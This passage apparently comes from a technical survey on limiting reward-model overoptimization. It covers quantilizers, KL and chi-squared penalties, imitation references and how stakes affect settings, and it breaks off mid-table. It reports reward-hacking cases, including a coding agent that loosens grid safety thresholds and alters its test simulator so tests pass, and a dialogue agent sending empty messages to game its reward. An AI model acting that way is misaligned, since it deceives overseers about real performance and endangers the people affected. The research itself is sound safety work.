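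New labels helped more than any change to the search. Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 labels on plans from the planner's own episodes, and hard search then scored 834 on the drawer task instead of 504. The score reached 975, above the imitation policy's 898, when they also used an ensemble that subtracted its members' disagreement from its predictions.

### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

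Most of these methods measure error on ordinary outputs, where the failures that optimization finds may hardly ever occur. If a failure has a probability of one in 10,000 under the reference policy, the chance of missing it in m independent ratings is 0.9999^m. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once therefore requires about 30,000 ratings, or 2,500 hours of expert work at five minutes per rating. With 3,000 ratings, the chance of seeing it is 26%.

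A sample with no failures also doesn't rule out frequent failures after optimization. If 3,000 rated answers include no failures, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. If failures were that common and always had the highest proxy scores, best-of-100 would select a failure almost 10% of the time.

The developer can do much better by rating the outputs that optimization would select. If the one-in-10,000 failure lies somewhere in the top 0.1% of proxy scores, it makes up a tenth of that slice, and 29 ratings from the slice give a 95% chance of seeing it. Finding 29 such outputs takes about 29,000 draws, but scoring the draws with the proxy takes little effort. This check would miss failures elsewhere in the ranking, but optimization also makes those less common. In reinforcement learning, the developer can instead rate outputs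 from saved copies of the trained model, since training can lead to outputs that the reference policy would practically never produce. For the same reason, the KL distance from the reference policy is not a reliable substitute for ratings.

Targeted rating still depends on experts recognizing the failure. They must also repeat it whenever the setting changes, because each value of n, q or β favors different outputs. Average error can also differ between prompts. Huang and colleagues note that it may be impossible to know where overoptimization begins for a particular prompt, and a setting calibrated on the average can be too loose for some questions and too strict for others.

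### Calibration that ages

The proxy's measured error depends on what users were asking when it was measured. Suppose the proxy overrates programming answers by 0.005 on average and medical answers by 0.2, and that 2.5% of requests are medical. Then k is about 0.01, and the best q in the running example is 0.14. If medical requests grow to 20%, k rises to 0.044 even if the model and the proxy stay the same. The guarantee at q = 0.14 falls from 0.86 to 0.62, and the best q rises to 0.30. Prinster and colleagues accept that their guarantee depends on stable contexts, and advise recalibrating when contexts shift or tolerating some gap in risk control.

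The system itself can cause the shift. *Take Goodhart Seriously* gives the example of a recommendation system whose suggestions gradually change what its users do, until the data behind its objective no longer describe them. The effect grows with the system's influence, so calibration may become outdated fastest for the most widely used products.

The paper mainly argues that developers cannot find the breaking point in advance. The effect of strong optimization depends on the tails of the error and of true value. To know those tails, a developer would need to describe the true goal mathematically, which nobody can do for a general-purpose assistant. The paper adds that the error is unlikely to have the lighter tail, because a proxy for complex human preferences leaves many things unconstrained and the error can grow along any of them. It concludes that general-purpose AI needs a principled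 limit on optimization, which developers could impose by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin or by restricting the model's capacity.

The argument shows why a sample cannot guarantee safety at an optimization strength nobody has tested. It is weaker for moderate optimization, because the mathematical results behind it concern specific families of distributions in the limit of extreme selection, and a developer choosing between 10 and 50 draws is far from that limit. The argument also doesn't provide a value for the setting. Developers can only set a safety margin relative to estimates like those above.

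Neth's "chill optimization" would find the breaking point by going past it, which is feasible when experts' ratings show the decline and the developer can undo the damage. *Take Goodhart Seriously* is mainly about capable agents that might resist correction, where the first failure could be irreversible. For those systems, the developer would have to stop before the ratings declined, and could not use the ratings to determine how much earlier to stop.

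## Does staying close to the reference policy limit the harm?

Every conservatism setting keeps the new policy close to the reference policy by some measure of distance. This protects true value only if a policy close to the reference cannot have much lower true value. Whether that holds depends on which measure the developer uses, where the proxy's errors lie, and how the reference policy behaves.

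### What each distance limits

The policy in the earlier example moves 1% of its probability onto a single response that the reference policy would produce once in a million draws. If this response causes a harm h that the proxy misses, and no other response causes any harm, the average harm rises from a millionth of h to a hundredth of h. The table adds total variation, the amount of probability moved, to the measures used so far.

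| Measure | Value here | What a limit on it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.01 | No event's probability changes by more than this |
| KL divergence | 0.08 nats | A limited change in average error, if the error has a known range |
| Chi-squared divergence | 100 | A limited change in average error, if the error's standard deviation under the reference policy is known |
| Maximum probability ratio | 10,000 | Average harm of at most this multiple of the reference policy's |

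Some researchers halve the chi-squared divergence, which makes it 50 here.

The chi-squared and ratio guarantees are exact in this example. The harm has a standard deviation of h/1,000 under the reference policy, and multiplying that by the square root of 100 gives h/100, the actual average harm. The KL guarantee, which *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* derives from a standard inequality, is much looser. If the proxy's error always lies in a range of width M, the average error changes by at most M × √(KL/2), which here is 0.2h, twenty times the actual change. Above 2 nats, this limit is larger than M and guarantees nothing, because the average error can't change by more than M anyway.

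A KL limit also restricts how common a rare response can become, but only weakly. If the reference policy produces a response one time in a million, a policy within 10 nats of it can produce that response 76% of the time. Best-of-n reaches 10 nats at about 60,000 draws and would produce the response at most 6% of the time. A KL budget that proved safe for best-of-n may therefore be unsafe for reinforcement learning.

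### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what a KL limit can guarantee when the proxy is true value plus an error that may have no upper limit. The guarantee depends on how quickly errors become less likely as they get larger. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, as it does for financial returns. Otherwise it is light-tailed, as when it is normally distributed.

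Suppose true value and error are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best policy under a KL penalty with weight β then has an average true value 1/β above the reference policy's and a KL divergence of 1/β² from it. Halving β doubles the gain in true value, so no β is too small. Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the penalty also raises true value without limit for other light-tailed errors, if the error is independent of true value and true value has no upper limit. The theorem applies to tails somewhat thinner than their definition of "light-tailed" requires. If the error's tail is exactly exponential, the proxy score can grow without limit as β approaches some value above zero, while true value stays bounded.

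Now suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for any x above 1. For a chosen threshold t, a policy can raise the chance of an error above t to 10/t and otherwise behave like the reference policy.

| Threshold t | Reference chance of exceeding it | New chance | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Gain in average proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 | 10,000 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 | 15 |
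| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 100 million | 15 |

The proxy gain stays the same while the KL divergence shrinks toward zero, and replacing the 10 with a larger number can make the gain arbitrarily large. With a normal error of the same standard deviation, the largest possible gain at 0.0003 nats would be 0.02.

The policy in the last row behaves like the reference policy in all but one of every 100,000 outputs. If true value is light-tailed, its average barely changes, so the policy is about as good as the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", though it is milder than the name suggests. But by the same arithmetic, if hidden harm is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can do an unlimited amount of it with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy.

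Limiting the chi-squared divergence would have blocked all three policies in the table, since their chi-squared divergence rises as their KL divergence falls. This limit fails if the error is so heavy-tailed that its standard deviation is infinite. A limit on the maximum ratio still works in that case, as long as the average error is finite.

Light tails are not enough without independence. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, true value has a standard deviation of 1. Outputs within one standard deviation of the average have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other outputs have no error. Almost every very high score then belongs to an ordinary output with a large error. As the developer selects for higher scores, average true value approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as zero, but among ordinary outputs the better ones need smaller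 errors to reach a high score, so selection favors those worth nearly 1.)

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, the larger model's scores were roughly normal. On random strings of tokens, the smaller model's scores were also roughly normal, but the larger model's were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable under the Llama model that producing it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13 nats from that model and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

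These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed. However, the researchers measured scores, not errors, and 16,000 samples are too few to show how common one-in-a-million errors are. If the errors were both light-tailed and independent of quality, Gao and colleagues should not have found overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the outputs with the largest errors also tend to have features people dislike. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

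A developer can remove a heavy tail by capping the proxy score. Researchers who train agents on Atari games do this by limiting each change in score to between −1 and 1. The cap can create a new error if true value is heavy-tailed. For example, capping a stock-trading agent's rewards would hide the size of its largest gains and losses.

### Adding a chi-squared penalty

Even when scores are capped, optimizing them under a KL penalty can make rare outputs common. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that the KL penalty is too weak and adds a chi-squared penalty to it. If scores range from 0 to R and the KL penalty has weight β, the best policy can make an output up to about e^(R/β) times as likely as it was under the reference policy. With the added penalty, the limit is about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and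 11.

Suppose the one-in-a-million response scores 1 and everything else scores 0. With a KL penalty alone, that response makes up 2% of outputs at β = 0.1 and 99.8% at β = 0.05. With both penalties, it makes up about 9 in a million outputs at β = 0.1 and 18 in a million at β = 0.05. A developer who sets β too low by a factor of two therefore makes a much smaller mistake with both penalties.

Huang and colleagues apply the idea to direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the logarithm of each response's probability ratio. Their method, χPO, changes one line of the training objective by adding the ratio itself to that logarithm.

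They illustrate the benefit with a case where the data are too sparse to reveal an error. Half the reference policy's answers are decent, with a true value of 0.5. Two rare answers each have a probability of one in 2,000, and one is worth 1 and the other 0. All the remaining answers are also worth 0. A dataset of 1,000 comparisons has about a one-in-seven chance of containing neither rare answer. If it contains neither, a reward model trained on it might score the worthless one at 1 and the excellent one at 0. The table shows how often the best policy under that mistaken reward model gives a decent answer.

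| β | KL penalty | KL and chi-squared penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 84% | 70% |
| 0.15 | 94% | 86% |
| 0.07 | 44% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 4% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 98% |

The KL penalty works well near β = 0.15, but at half that value the worthless rare answer becomes the most common. With both penalties, any β between 0.01 and 0.07 gives the decent answer nearly every time. Huang and colleagues also construct a more complicated case in which no β makes the KL penalty competitive.

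Their theory offers limited help in choosing β. The best value depends on how well the data cover the policy the developer hopes to match, and they write that it is unclear how to select that value from data. When the coverage is unknown, they recommend making β inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, which gives a slightly weaker guarantee. Four times as many comparisons would halve β. Developers can use this rule to adjust β as data accumulate, but the formula's constant grows exponentially with the range of true rewards, so the formula is a poor guide to the initial value.

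### Closeness over many steps

Unlike a chatbot that answers a single question, a system that acts over a longer period can stay close to the reference policy at each step and still end up in situations that policy seldom reaches. Suppose the reference policy is a driver with a one-in-10,000 chance of leaving the road at each step, and a new policy has a one-in-100 chance. The KL divergence is only 0.04 nats per step. Over 500 steps, the driver has a 5% chance of leaving the road at least once, and the new policy has a 99% chance.

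*Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, gives an example with a simulated insulin pump. The proxy counts the cost of insulin, so the optimized policy gives slightly less insulin at each moment than the reference policy. The two policies' actions look almost the same, but under the optimized policy the patient's blood glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The researchers therefore compare how often each policy reaches each combination of situation and action. They prove that, in general, almost no limit on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement.

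They call a function a proxy if it correlates with true value across what the reference policy does, and they say reward hacking has occurred if the optimized policy has lower true value than the reference policy. In a traffic simulation, for instance, average speed is a reasonable proxy because higher speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary driving. But maximizing it led the autonomous cars to block highway on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

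Let r be the correlation and z the gain in average proxy score, in standard deviations. The researchers prove that the gain in true value, also in standard deviations, is at least

(1/r) × [z − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence)],

with the divergence taken over situations and actions. This framework, on which Liu and colleagues later built, also suggests a setting, which is to maximize average proxy minus λ times the square root of the divergence, where λ is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. This factor is 0.95 for a correlation of 0.3, 0.71 for 0.7 and 0.44 for 0.9. Even a strong correlation therefore calls for almost half of the full penalty.

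The researchers tested several limits in five environments. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs at the best setting of each limit. For the chatbot, a larger reward model stood in for true value.

| Task | Reference policy | No limit | KL on actions | Chi-squared on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
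| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Limiting either the policy's actions or the situations it reached prevented the collapses seen without a limit. Limiting situations rather than actions mattered most for glucose, where the KL limit on actions gave no improvement over the reference policy. The choice between KL and chi-squared mattered less. For the chatbot, where limiting actions and limiting situations are equivalent, the advantage of chi-squared was within the variation between runs. In the pandemic task, a KL limit on situations gave the best result (−10.24).

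The researchers identified each best setting by measuring true reward, which a developer cannot do. But they also found that the chi-squared limits and the limits on situations worked over a wider range of settings, so a developer has more room for error with these limits.

### When the reference policy is a learned imitation

The guarantees so far measure distance from the reference policy. Often, people trust the behavior of human experts, but the developer has only a model trained to imitate them. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to the imitation does not ensure staying close to the experts.

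Suppose the experts would never take some action, but the imitator, which has limited data, gives it a probability of one in 22,000. The imitator is still an excellent model of the experts by the usual standard. But an agent allowed a KL divergence of 10 nats from the imitator can take that action every time, because the natural logarithm of 22,000 is about 10, and the agent's KL divergence from the experts is then infinite.

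Cohen and colleagues prove that this problem persists even for an ideal imitator, which considers every computable explanation of the experts' behavior and favors those with shorter programs. For each explanation, there is another that makes the same predictions until some new event occurs, then predicts that the experts will maximize the proxy. Both fit the past data equally well, so the imitator has to give the second some weight. If the switch takes 20 extra bits to describe, that weight is at least about a millionth of the first explanation's. Once such an event happens, the agent can maximize the proxy with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats, however long it continues to act.

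More training data barely helps, because it rules out only triggers that have already occurred, and simple new events keep happening. Cohen and colleagues prove that the safe KL budget grows more slowly with experience than any computable function that grows without limit.

The ideal imitator is impossible to build, so the experiment tested part of the argument with Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text. An agent played a teacher in a conversation, and Mixtral played the student. Another model scored how positive the student's replies were, and that score was the agent's reward. The reference policy was Mixtral's own prediction of what a teacher would say. The agent was designed so that its KL divergence from this policy over the whole conversation could not exceed a set limit, either 10 or 20 nats.

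The agents learned to send empty messages. Mixtral, as the student, then tended to reply with empty messages too, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, 0.5 out of 1. The first few empty messages used up much of the KL budget, but after them Mixtral predicted more, so continuing added almost no KL divergence. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you."

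GPT-3.5 rated the unoptimized model's transcripts above the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons and above the 20-nat agent's in 89%. Lengthening the conversation at a fixed KL budget reduced the KL per token but did not make silence less frequent, and with a budget of 20 nats it made silence more frequent. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to limit the total KL instead of the KL per token.

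Limiting total variation instead of KL divergence would be worse. Under a total variation limit, a policy provably makes only the proxy's best actions more likely, even if the reference policy copies the experts perfectly. A finite KL limit at least prevents the policy from taking any action that the reference policy never takes.

They propose a more cautious imitator that keeps a set of plausible models of the experts and gives each action the lowest probability that any model assigns it. Suppose one model gives three actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The imitator uses 0.5, 0.3 and 0. These sum to 0.8, so it asks a human for help the remaining 20% of the time. If the set includes a correct model of the experts, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the experts do. An agent within 10 nats of this imitator is then also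 within 10 nats of the experts.

Requests for help become rare over time because, in theory, the chance of asking exceeds any given level only finitely many times. But nobody knows how to build this imitator efficiently. Barla and colleagues' ensemble, which uses the lowest probability assigned by any of several language models, resembles it on a small scale. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to rely on ensembles where a catastrophe is possible, unless a strong argument shows that the members cover all the relevant possibilities.

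### Errors in ordinary outputs

Even a good distance measure and an accurate reference policy do not protect against a proxy that is wrong about common outputs. The earlier example from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* shows this in a model with five possible outputs and two proxies, which is small enough to calculate exactly.

| Output | Reference probability | True value | Proxy A | Proxy B |
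|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates the two rarest outputs, and proxy B, from the earlier example, overrates the most common output. The next table compares both proxies at the same settings, with the KL divergence from the reference policy in parentheses.

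| Setting | True value under proxy A | True value under proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.17 | 0.67 (1.15 nats) | 0.19 (0.27 nats) |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 0.40 (2.66 nats) | 0.09 (0.47 nats) |
| Best-of-8 | 0.68 (1.11 nats) | 0.00 (0.67 nats) |

As optimization increases, true value rises to a peak and then falls under proxy A, but falls from the start under proxy B. The best n for proxy A, eight draws, makes the system useless under proxy B. A developer who tuned n on one reward model and kept the same n after replacing that model could therefore do great harm.

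The developer could not have detected the harm from the distances either, because each policy under proxy B is closer to the reference policy than its counterpart under proxy A. Even a policy that always produced output a would have a maximum ratio of only 2. Distance measures depend on how much rarer an output was before optimization, and output a was never rare. The paper also gives a three-output example in which moving 0.28 nats away from the reference policy reduces the proxy's overestimate, while moving 0.013 nats in another direction increases it.

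Ratings protect against this kind of error better than a distance limit does. Output a makes up half of the reference policy's outputs, so a developer who checked twenty of them would see it about ten times.

### Very capable systems

A capable agent may find harmful outcomes that nobody has seen, so there are no examples to rate. Marklund and colleagues, whose theorems concern this case, give the example of a coding agent that runs software for an electricity grid. Its proxy rewards fewer outages and passing scores on simulated tests. Because safety shutdowns cause most outages, the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, and it alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designers could fix either problem once they noticed it, but they could not list every such problem in advance.

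The main theorem gives the least information that designers must supply to keep a perfectly informed maximizer above a safety threshold:

bits of information ≥ (1/a) × KL(s ‖ b).

Here s is the safety threshold, b is roughly the value an agent would achieve by maximizing an arbitrary objective, and the KL divergence compares two coins that land heads with probabilities s and b. The quantity a is the greatest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome it aimed for. A list of safe outcomes is useless if the agent cannot reach any of them, so the designers have to describe about 1/a alternatives.

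With s = 0.5 and b = 0.001, the KL factor is about 4 bits. If a is one in a million, the designers need at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which a preference dataset could hold. If a is one in 10¹⁵, they need at least 500 terabytes. Marklund and colleagues do not estimate a, but they argue that it is extremely small for a coding agent because each outcome is a long history of prompts, data and logs.

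The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. A second version allows groups of outcomes that share a value, and a becomes the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this chance could be just as small. But if the relevant group contained the outcomes in which the grid keeps running, and an agent could reach it half the time, the bound would fall to 8 bits. The theorem gives a precise reason to limit capable maximizers, but whether the danger is as great as Marklund and colleagues suggest depends on how well people's values generalize.

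A further theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, considers a KL penalty that keeps the agent near a random choice among the best untrained policies. If some of those policies turn out better than others, some combination of proxy and penalty strength produces a better result than the untrained policies, however few bits the designers can communicate. The improvement could be very small, and the theorem does not show that a developer's existing proxy would work.

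### Unsafe reference policies

The untrained policies in that theorem are harmless because they know nothing about the world. An untrained coding agent, for example, could hardly write a change that anyone would accept. A pretrained language model has already learned a great deal from human text, including how to do harm, so a developer cannot rely on its ignorance to assume it is safe.

All the guarantees in this section are relative to the reference policy. In *Correlated Proxies*, for example, a policy that does as much damage as its reference policy does not count as reward hacking. Under the quantilizer bound, optimization can multiply the reference policy's own hidden harm. For Cohen and colleagues, a trusted policy only has to avoid the particular outcomes the developer is worried about, and they describe the policy behind ChatGPT as "(somewhat) trusted".

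A developer who strengthens the KL penalty to guard against unknown errors in the proxy also preserves more of the bad behavior that the proxy correctly identifies. Suppose 5% of the reference policy's answers are harmful, and the reward model scores them one point below the rest. With β = 0.5, harmful answers fall to 0.7% of the total, but with β = 1 they fall only to 1.9%.

The developer can avoid this trade-off by removing the known harm first. Removing the harmful 5% entirely moves the policy only 0.05 nats from the reference and raises no other answer's probability by more than about 5%. The developer can then use the filtered policy as the new reference. A filter only removes harms that somebody can recognize, so the developer still has to allow for unrecognized harms when choosing k or β.

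A poor reference policy also limits what cautious optimization can achieve. In the pandemic simulation, the reference policy scored −12.26 and a policy trained on true reward scored −2.65, but the best score under any distance limit tested was −10.24. Getting closer to −2.65 would probably have required a better reference policy, such as one based on more successful pandemic responses, because loosening the limit eventually caused the same collapse as optimizing the proxy with no limit.

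## How the stakes and the place of use should change the setting

The same chatbot can help one person word a birthday message and another decide whether a chest pain needs an ambulance. Its proxy may be equally wrong in both cases, but a mistake about the chest pain does far more harm. In the running example, a developer can represent this difference by multiplying every hidden harm by a stakes factor s and leaving the proxy scores unchanged.

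### What higher stakes do to each rule

With higher stakes, a q-quantilizer guarantees an average true value of 1 − q/2 − sk/q. The earlier worst-case derivation then gives

q = √(2sk), with a guarantee of 1 − √(2sk).

The table starts from k = 0.005. The Bayesian assigns probability p = 1/4 to the harm being at the top of the ranking, so q = √(2psk). The satisficing developer wants a true value of 0.7.

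| Stakes s | Worst-case q (guarantee) | Bayesian q (expected value) | Satisficing q (largest k tolerated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 (0.90) | 0.05 (0.95) | 0.30 (0.045) |
| 16 | 0.40 (0.60) | 0.20 (0.74) | 0.30 (0.0028) |
| 100 | 1.00 (0) | 0.50 (0.13) | 0.30 (0.00045) |

Under the worst-case rule, multiplying the stakes by sixteen has the same effect as raising k to 0.08. At a hundred times the stakes, the rule's best policy is imitation, with a guaranteed value of zero. If not deploying is also worth zero, the developer might as well not deploy at those stakes, and should not deploy at higher ones.

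The Bayesian developer still deploys at s = 100, accepting a one-in-four chance of a true value of −0.25 for a three-in-four chance of 0.25, but stops deploying at about s = 120.

A satisficing developer with a fixed target picks q = 0.3 whatever the stakes. Higher stakes only reduce the hidden cost that is tolerable at this setting. At s = 16, a hidden cost of 0.005 is too high, so the developer has to lower the target or keep the system off the market. Raising the target because serious uses need better results makes things worse. A target of 0.9 leads to q = 0.1, which at s = 16 guarantees only 0.15.

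Not deploying is rarely worth exactly zero. If the developer already has a product worth 0.5, the new system has to guarantee more than that, which it can do only while s is below 25. If the alternative is the people whom the reference policy imitates, higher stakes also reduce the value of their work, because they cause the same hidden harm. The quantilizer's guaranteed advantage over them is (1 − q)²/2, which falls from 0.41 at s = 1 to 0.18 at s = 16 and reaches zero at s = 100, but never becomes negative.

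### When losses have no upper limit

If some output could do unlimited harm, every policy that might produce it has an infinitely bad worst case, so a worst-case rule seems to forbid everything.

This objection mostly does not apply to Taylor's bound, which limits the average harm of the reference policy rather than the largest harm. For example, one output in a million could do a harm of 5,000, or one in a billion could do a harm of 5 million. In both cases k is 0.005 and the best q is 0.1.

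The objection returns if nobody can put a limit on k, the average harm under the reference policy. A quantilizer can add up to (1/q − 1) × k to that harm, so the added harm has no known limit either, except at q = 1, where it is zero for any k. In this case the rule therefore forbids optimization but still permits exact imitation of behavior that people already accept. Cohen and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt that a trained imitator is exact enough.

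Refusing to deploy can also have an unlimited worst case, for example if the system would have found a treatment for a spreading disease. The rule then cannot rank the options until someone dismisses some possibilities as too unlikely, which is a step toward the Bayesian rule. But the Bayesian rule also needs a figure for how bad things could get. A Bayesian who gives the bad case a probability of one in a million will still choose imitation once s reaches 100 million, and if s has no upper limit, no probability is small enough to ignore.

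### How much confidence to require

The stakes also affect how sure a developer should be of k before relying on it. The philosopher Richard Rudner made the general argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He argued that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how serious a mistake would be. The claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient needs more evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had insisted on being that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

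Suppose releasing a system gains g if the proxy is sound and loses L if it is not. Release is then worthwhile on average only if the probability that the proxy is unsound is below g/(g + L). This threshold is 1/2 if the loss equals the gain, and 1/100 if the loss is 99 times as large.

Some philosophers objected that scientists only report probabilities and leave the decision to others. Rudner answered that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Jeffrey (1956) replied that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is not a scientist's job. A company could follow Jeffrey by having one team estimate a distribution for k and another choose q. This division suits a Bayesian rule, but a worst-case rule needs a single upper limit on k, and whoever chooses the confidence level for that limit has already made the judgment Rudner described.

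In the running example, demanding more confidence lowers the guarantee only slightly. With 1,000 ratings and an average error of 0.01, going from 95% to 99.99% confidence raises the upper limit on k from 0.020 to 0.030. That raises q from 0.20 to 0.24 and lowers the guarantee from 0.80 to 0.76. This precaution doesn't replace an estimate of how much harm a failure would do, and the figures still assume that no single error exceeds 1.

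### What makes the stakes high

The factor s combines several features of a product, and some of them change more than the value of q.

In Carey's case of capped harm, a worst-case rule could favor maximization. With k = 0.005 and a cap of 0.05 at ordinary stakes, maximization guarantees 1 − 0.05s, which beats every quantilizer while s is below 4. Just above s = 4, the best choice jumps from maximization to q = 0.2. A developer who moves from a harmless use to a slightly more serious one could therefore need a large change in the setting.

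Reversible harm counts for less. If the developer can reverse three-quarters of the harm, the effective stakes fall to a quarter of their original value and q halves. This reduction applies only if someone notices the harm by some means other than the proxy. Under the same condition, reversibility also makes Neth's "chill optimization" feasible.

Errors that affect many users at once can raise the stakes well above what the average harm indicates. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of giving each of 10,000 users a harmful answer. If the errors are independent, about 100 users suffer. If they all come from one shared flaw, there is a 1% chance that everyone suffers and a 99% chance that nobody does. The average is 100 either way, so the formulas above give the same q. But hospitals and banks can often cope with scattered failures but not simultaneous ones. If the damage grew with the square of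 the number of people affected at once, the shared flaw would do about 99 times as much damage on average, which would move q from 0.1 to nearly 1. Every user of a popular chatbot gets the same model, trained against the same proxy, so its errors are likely to be shared.

Having a person check each output lowers the stakes. A reviewer who catches 15 of every 16 harmful outputs cancels a sixteenfold increase in s and brings q back from 0.4 to 0.1. But if the developer trained the proxy on human approval, the reviewer may miss the same harmful outputs that the proxy scores too highly. If the reviewer catches only half of the harmful outputs that optimization selects, the effective stakes are 8 and q should be 0.28. The developer therefore needs to measure the catch rate on selected outputs.

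Caution also gives up benefits. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting how strongly an agent optimizes restricts all its planning, at "a significant performance cost", and does not expect this to be a cost-effective safeguard. If a factor g multiplies the value of a better score, the best worst-case setting is q = √(2sk/g), so stakes and benefits affect it only through their ratio, s/g. Serving ten times as many people multiplies both by ten and leaves q unchanged, unless the errors are shared. Medical advice for people who have no doctor has high stakes but also high benefits.

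The argument that conservatism gives up too much true value is weak where q is small, since q = 0.1 gives up at most 0.05 in the running example. It is stronger at s = 16, where q = 0.4 gives up as much as 0.2. Ignoring the limit there would not solve the problem, because q = 0.01 could lead to a true value of −7. The developer would do better to lower s first, by adding review or a way to undo mistakes, and then loosen q.

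### Many decisions in a row

When a chatbot answers a thousand unrelated questions, each answer is a separate decision. The harms and benefits both add up across the answers, so the best q is the same as for a single question.

When harm depends on a whole sequence of actions, the risk from an agent can compound over a long task. A quantilizer applied at each step can make each action up to 1/q times as likely as under the reference policy, so over T steps it can make a particular sequence up to (1/q)^T times as likely. Suppose a disaster takes five deliberate steps, and the reference policy takes each with probability 1 in 100. The reference policy would complete all five once in 10 billion attempts. With q = 0.1 at every step, the agent could complete them as often as once in 100,000 attempts.

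To keep the overall ratio at 10, the developer has to set q to 10^(−1/T).

| Steps T | q at each step | Average proxy score per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.794 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.977 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.50 |

Over 100 steps, the agent does little more than imitate. Best-of-n is even less suitable because drawing just two candidates doubles the maximum ratio, so an agent could do this at only three of the 100 steps.

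The developer can get a higher average score at the same maximum ratio by choosing among whole runs instead of at each step. Suppose the reference policy's scores at the 100 steps are independent and its total score averages 50. Per-step quantilization with q = 0.977 raises this average to about 51.1. Drawing complete runs and picking at random from the top tenth by total score raises it to about 55.1. The maximum ratio is 10 in both cases. Choosing among whole runs requires a simulator, or work such as a document or a code change that nobody has acted on yet, so it is impossible when each action immediately affects the world.

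Checkpoints also help. If a person reviews the work every 10 steps and can undo all of it, the developer can apply the ratio of 10 to each 10-step stretch separately and use q = 0.794 throughout. If the reviewer misses a harmful stretch, the ratios multiply across stretches again.

A fixed q also doesn't adjust to what an agent learns. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies quantilizing agents with a threshold set in advance and leaves open when an agent could adjust its own threshold as it acts.

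### A robot with a faulty simulator

Robots make many decisions in a row, and nobody can check each movement. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, tested best-of-n on a simulated robot arm. A trained model proposed n short sequences of movements. A second simulator predicted what each would do and scored it, giving equal weight to safety and progress on the task. The robot carried out the start of the highest-scoring sequence, then repeated the process. The 60 test cases included handing over a can of soda and working near simulated human hands.

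The researchers put deliberate errors into the scoring simulator only. These errors either shifted object positions by about 10 centimeters in each direction or set the arm's strength too low or too high. Averaged over these errors, raising n from 1 to 75 still helped a little. The share of runs in which the robot finished the task without a safety violation rose from 43.8% to 47.0%, and violations fell from 10.3% to 9.1%. With a perfect simulator, the figures at n = 75 were 49.8% and 4.5%.

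The average trend reversed sharply in some groups of tasks. In the hardest tasks near people, with the arm modeled as too strong, safe completion fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. The researchers chose these groups after seeing the results, so the groups show that such reversals can happen, but not how often.

They then kept n at 75 and varied how strongly the choice favored the highest score. This strength is the inverse of a selection temperature, so a larger value is less conservative. The table lists safe completion first and violations second.

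| Error in the simulator | Always the top score | An intermediate strength |
|---|---|---|
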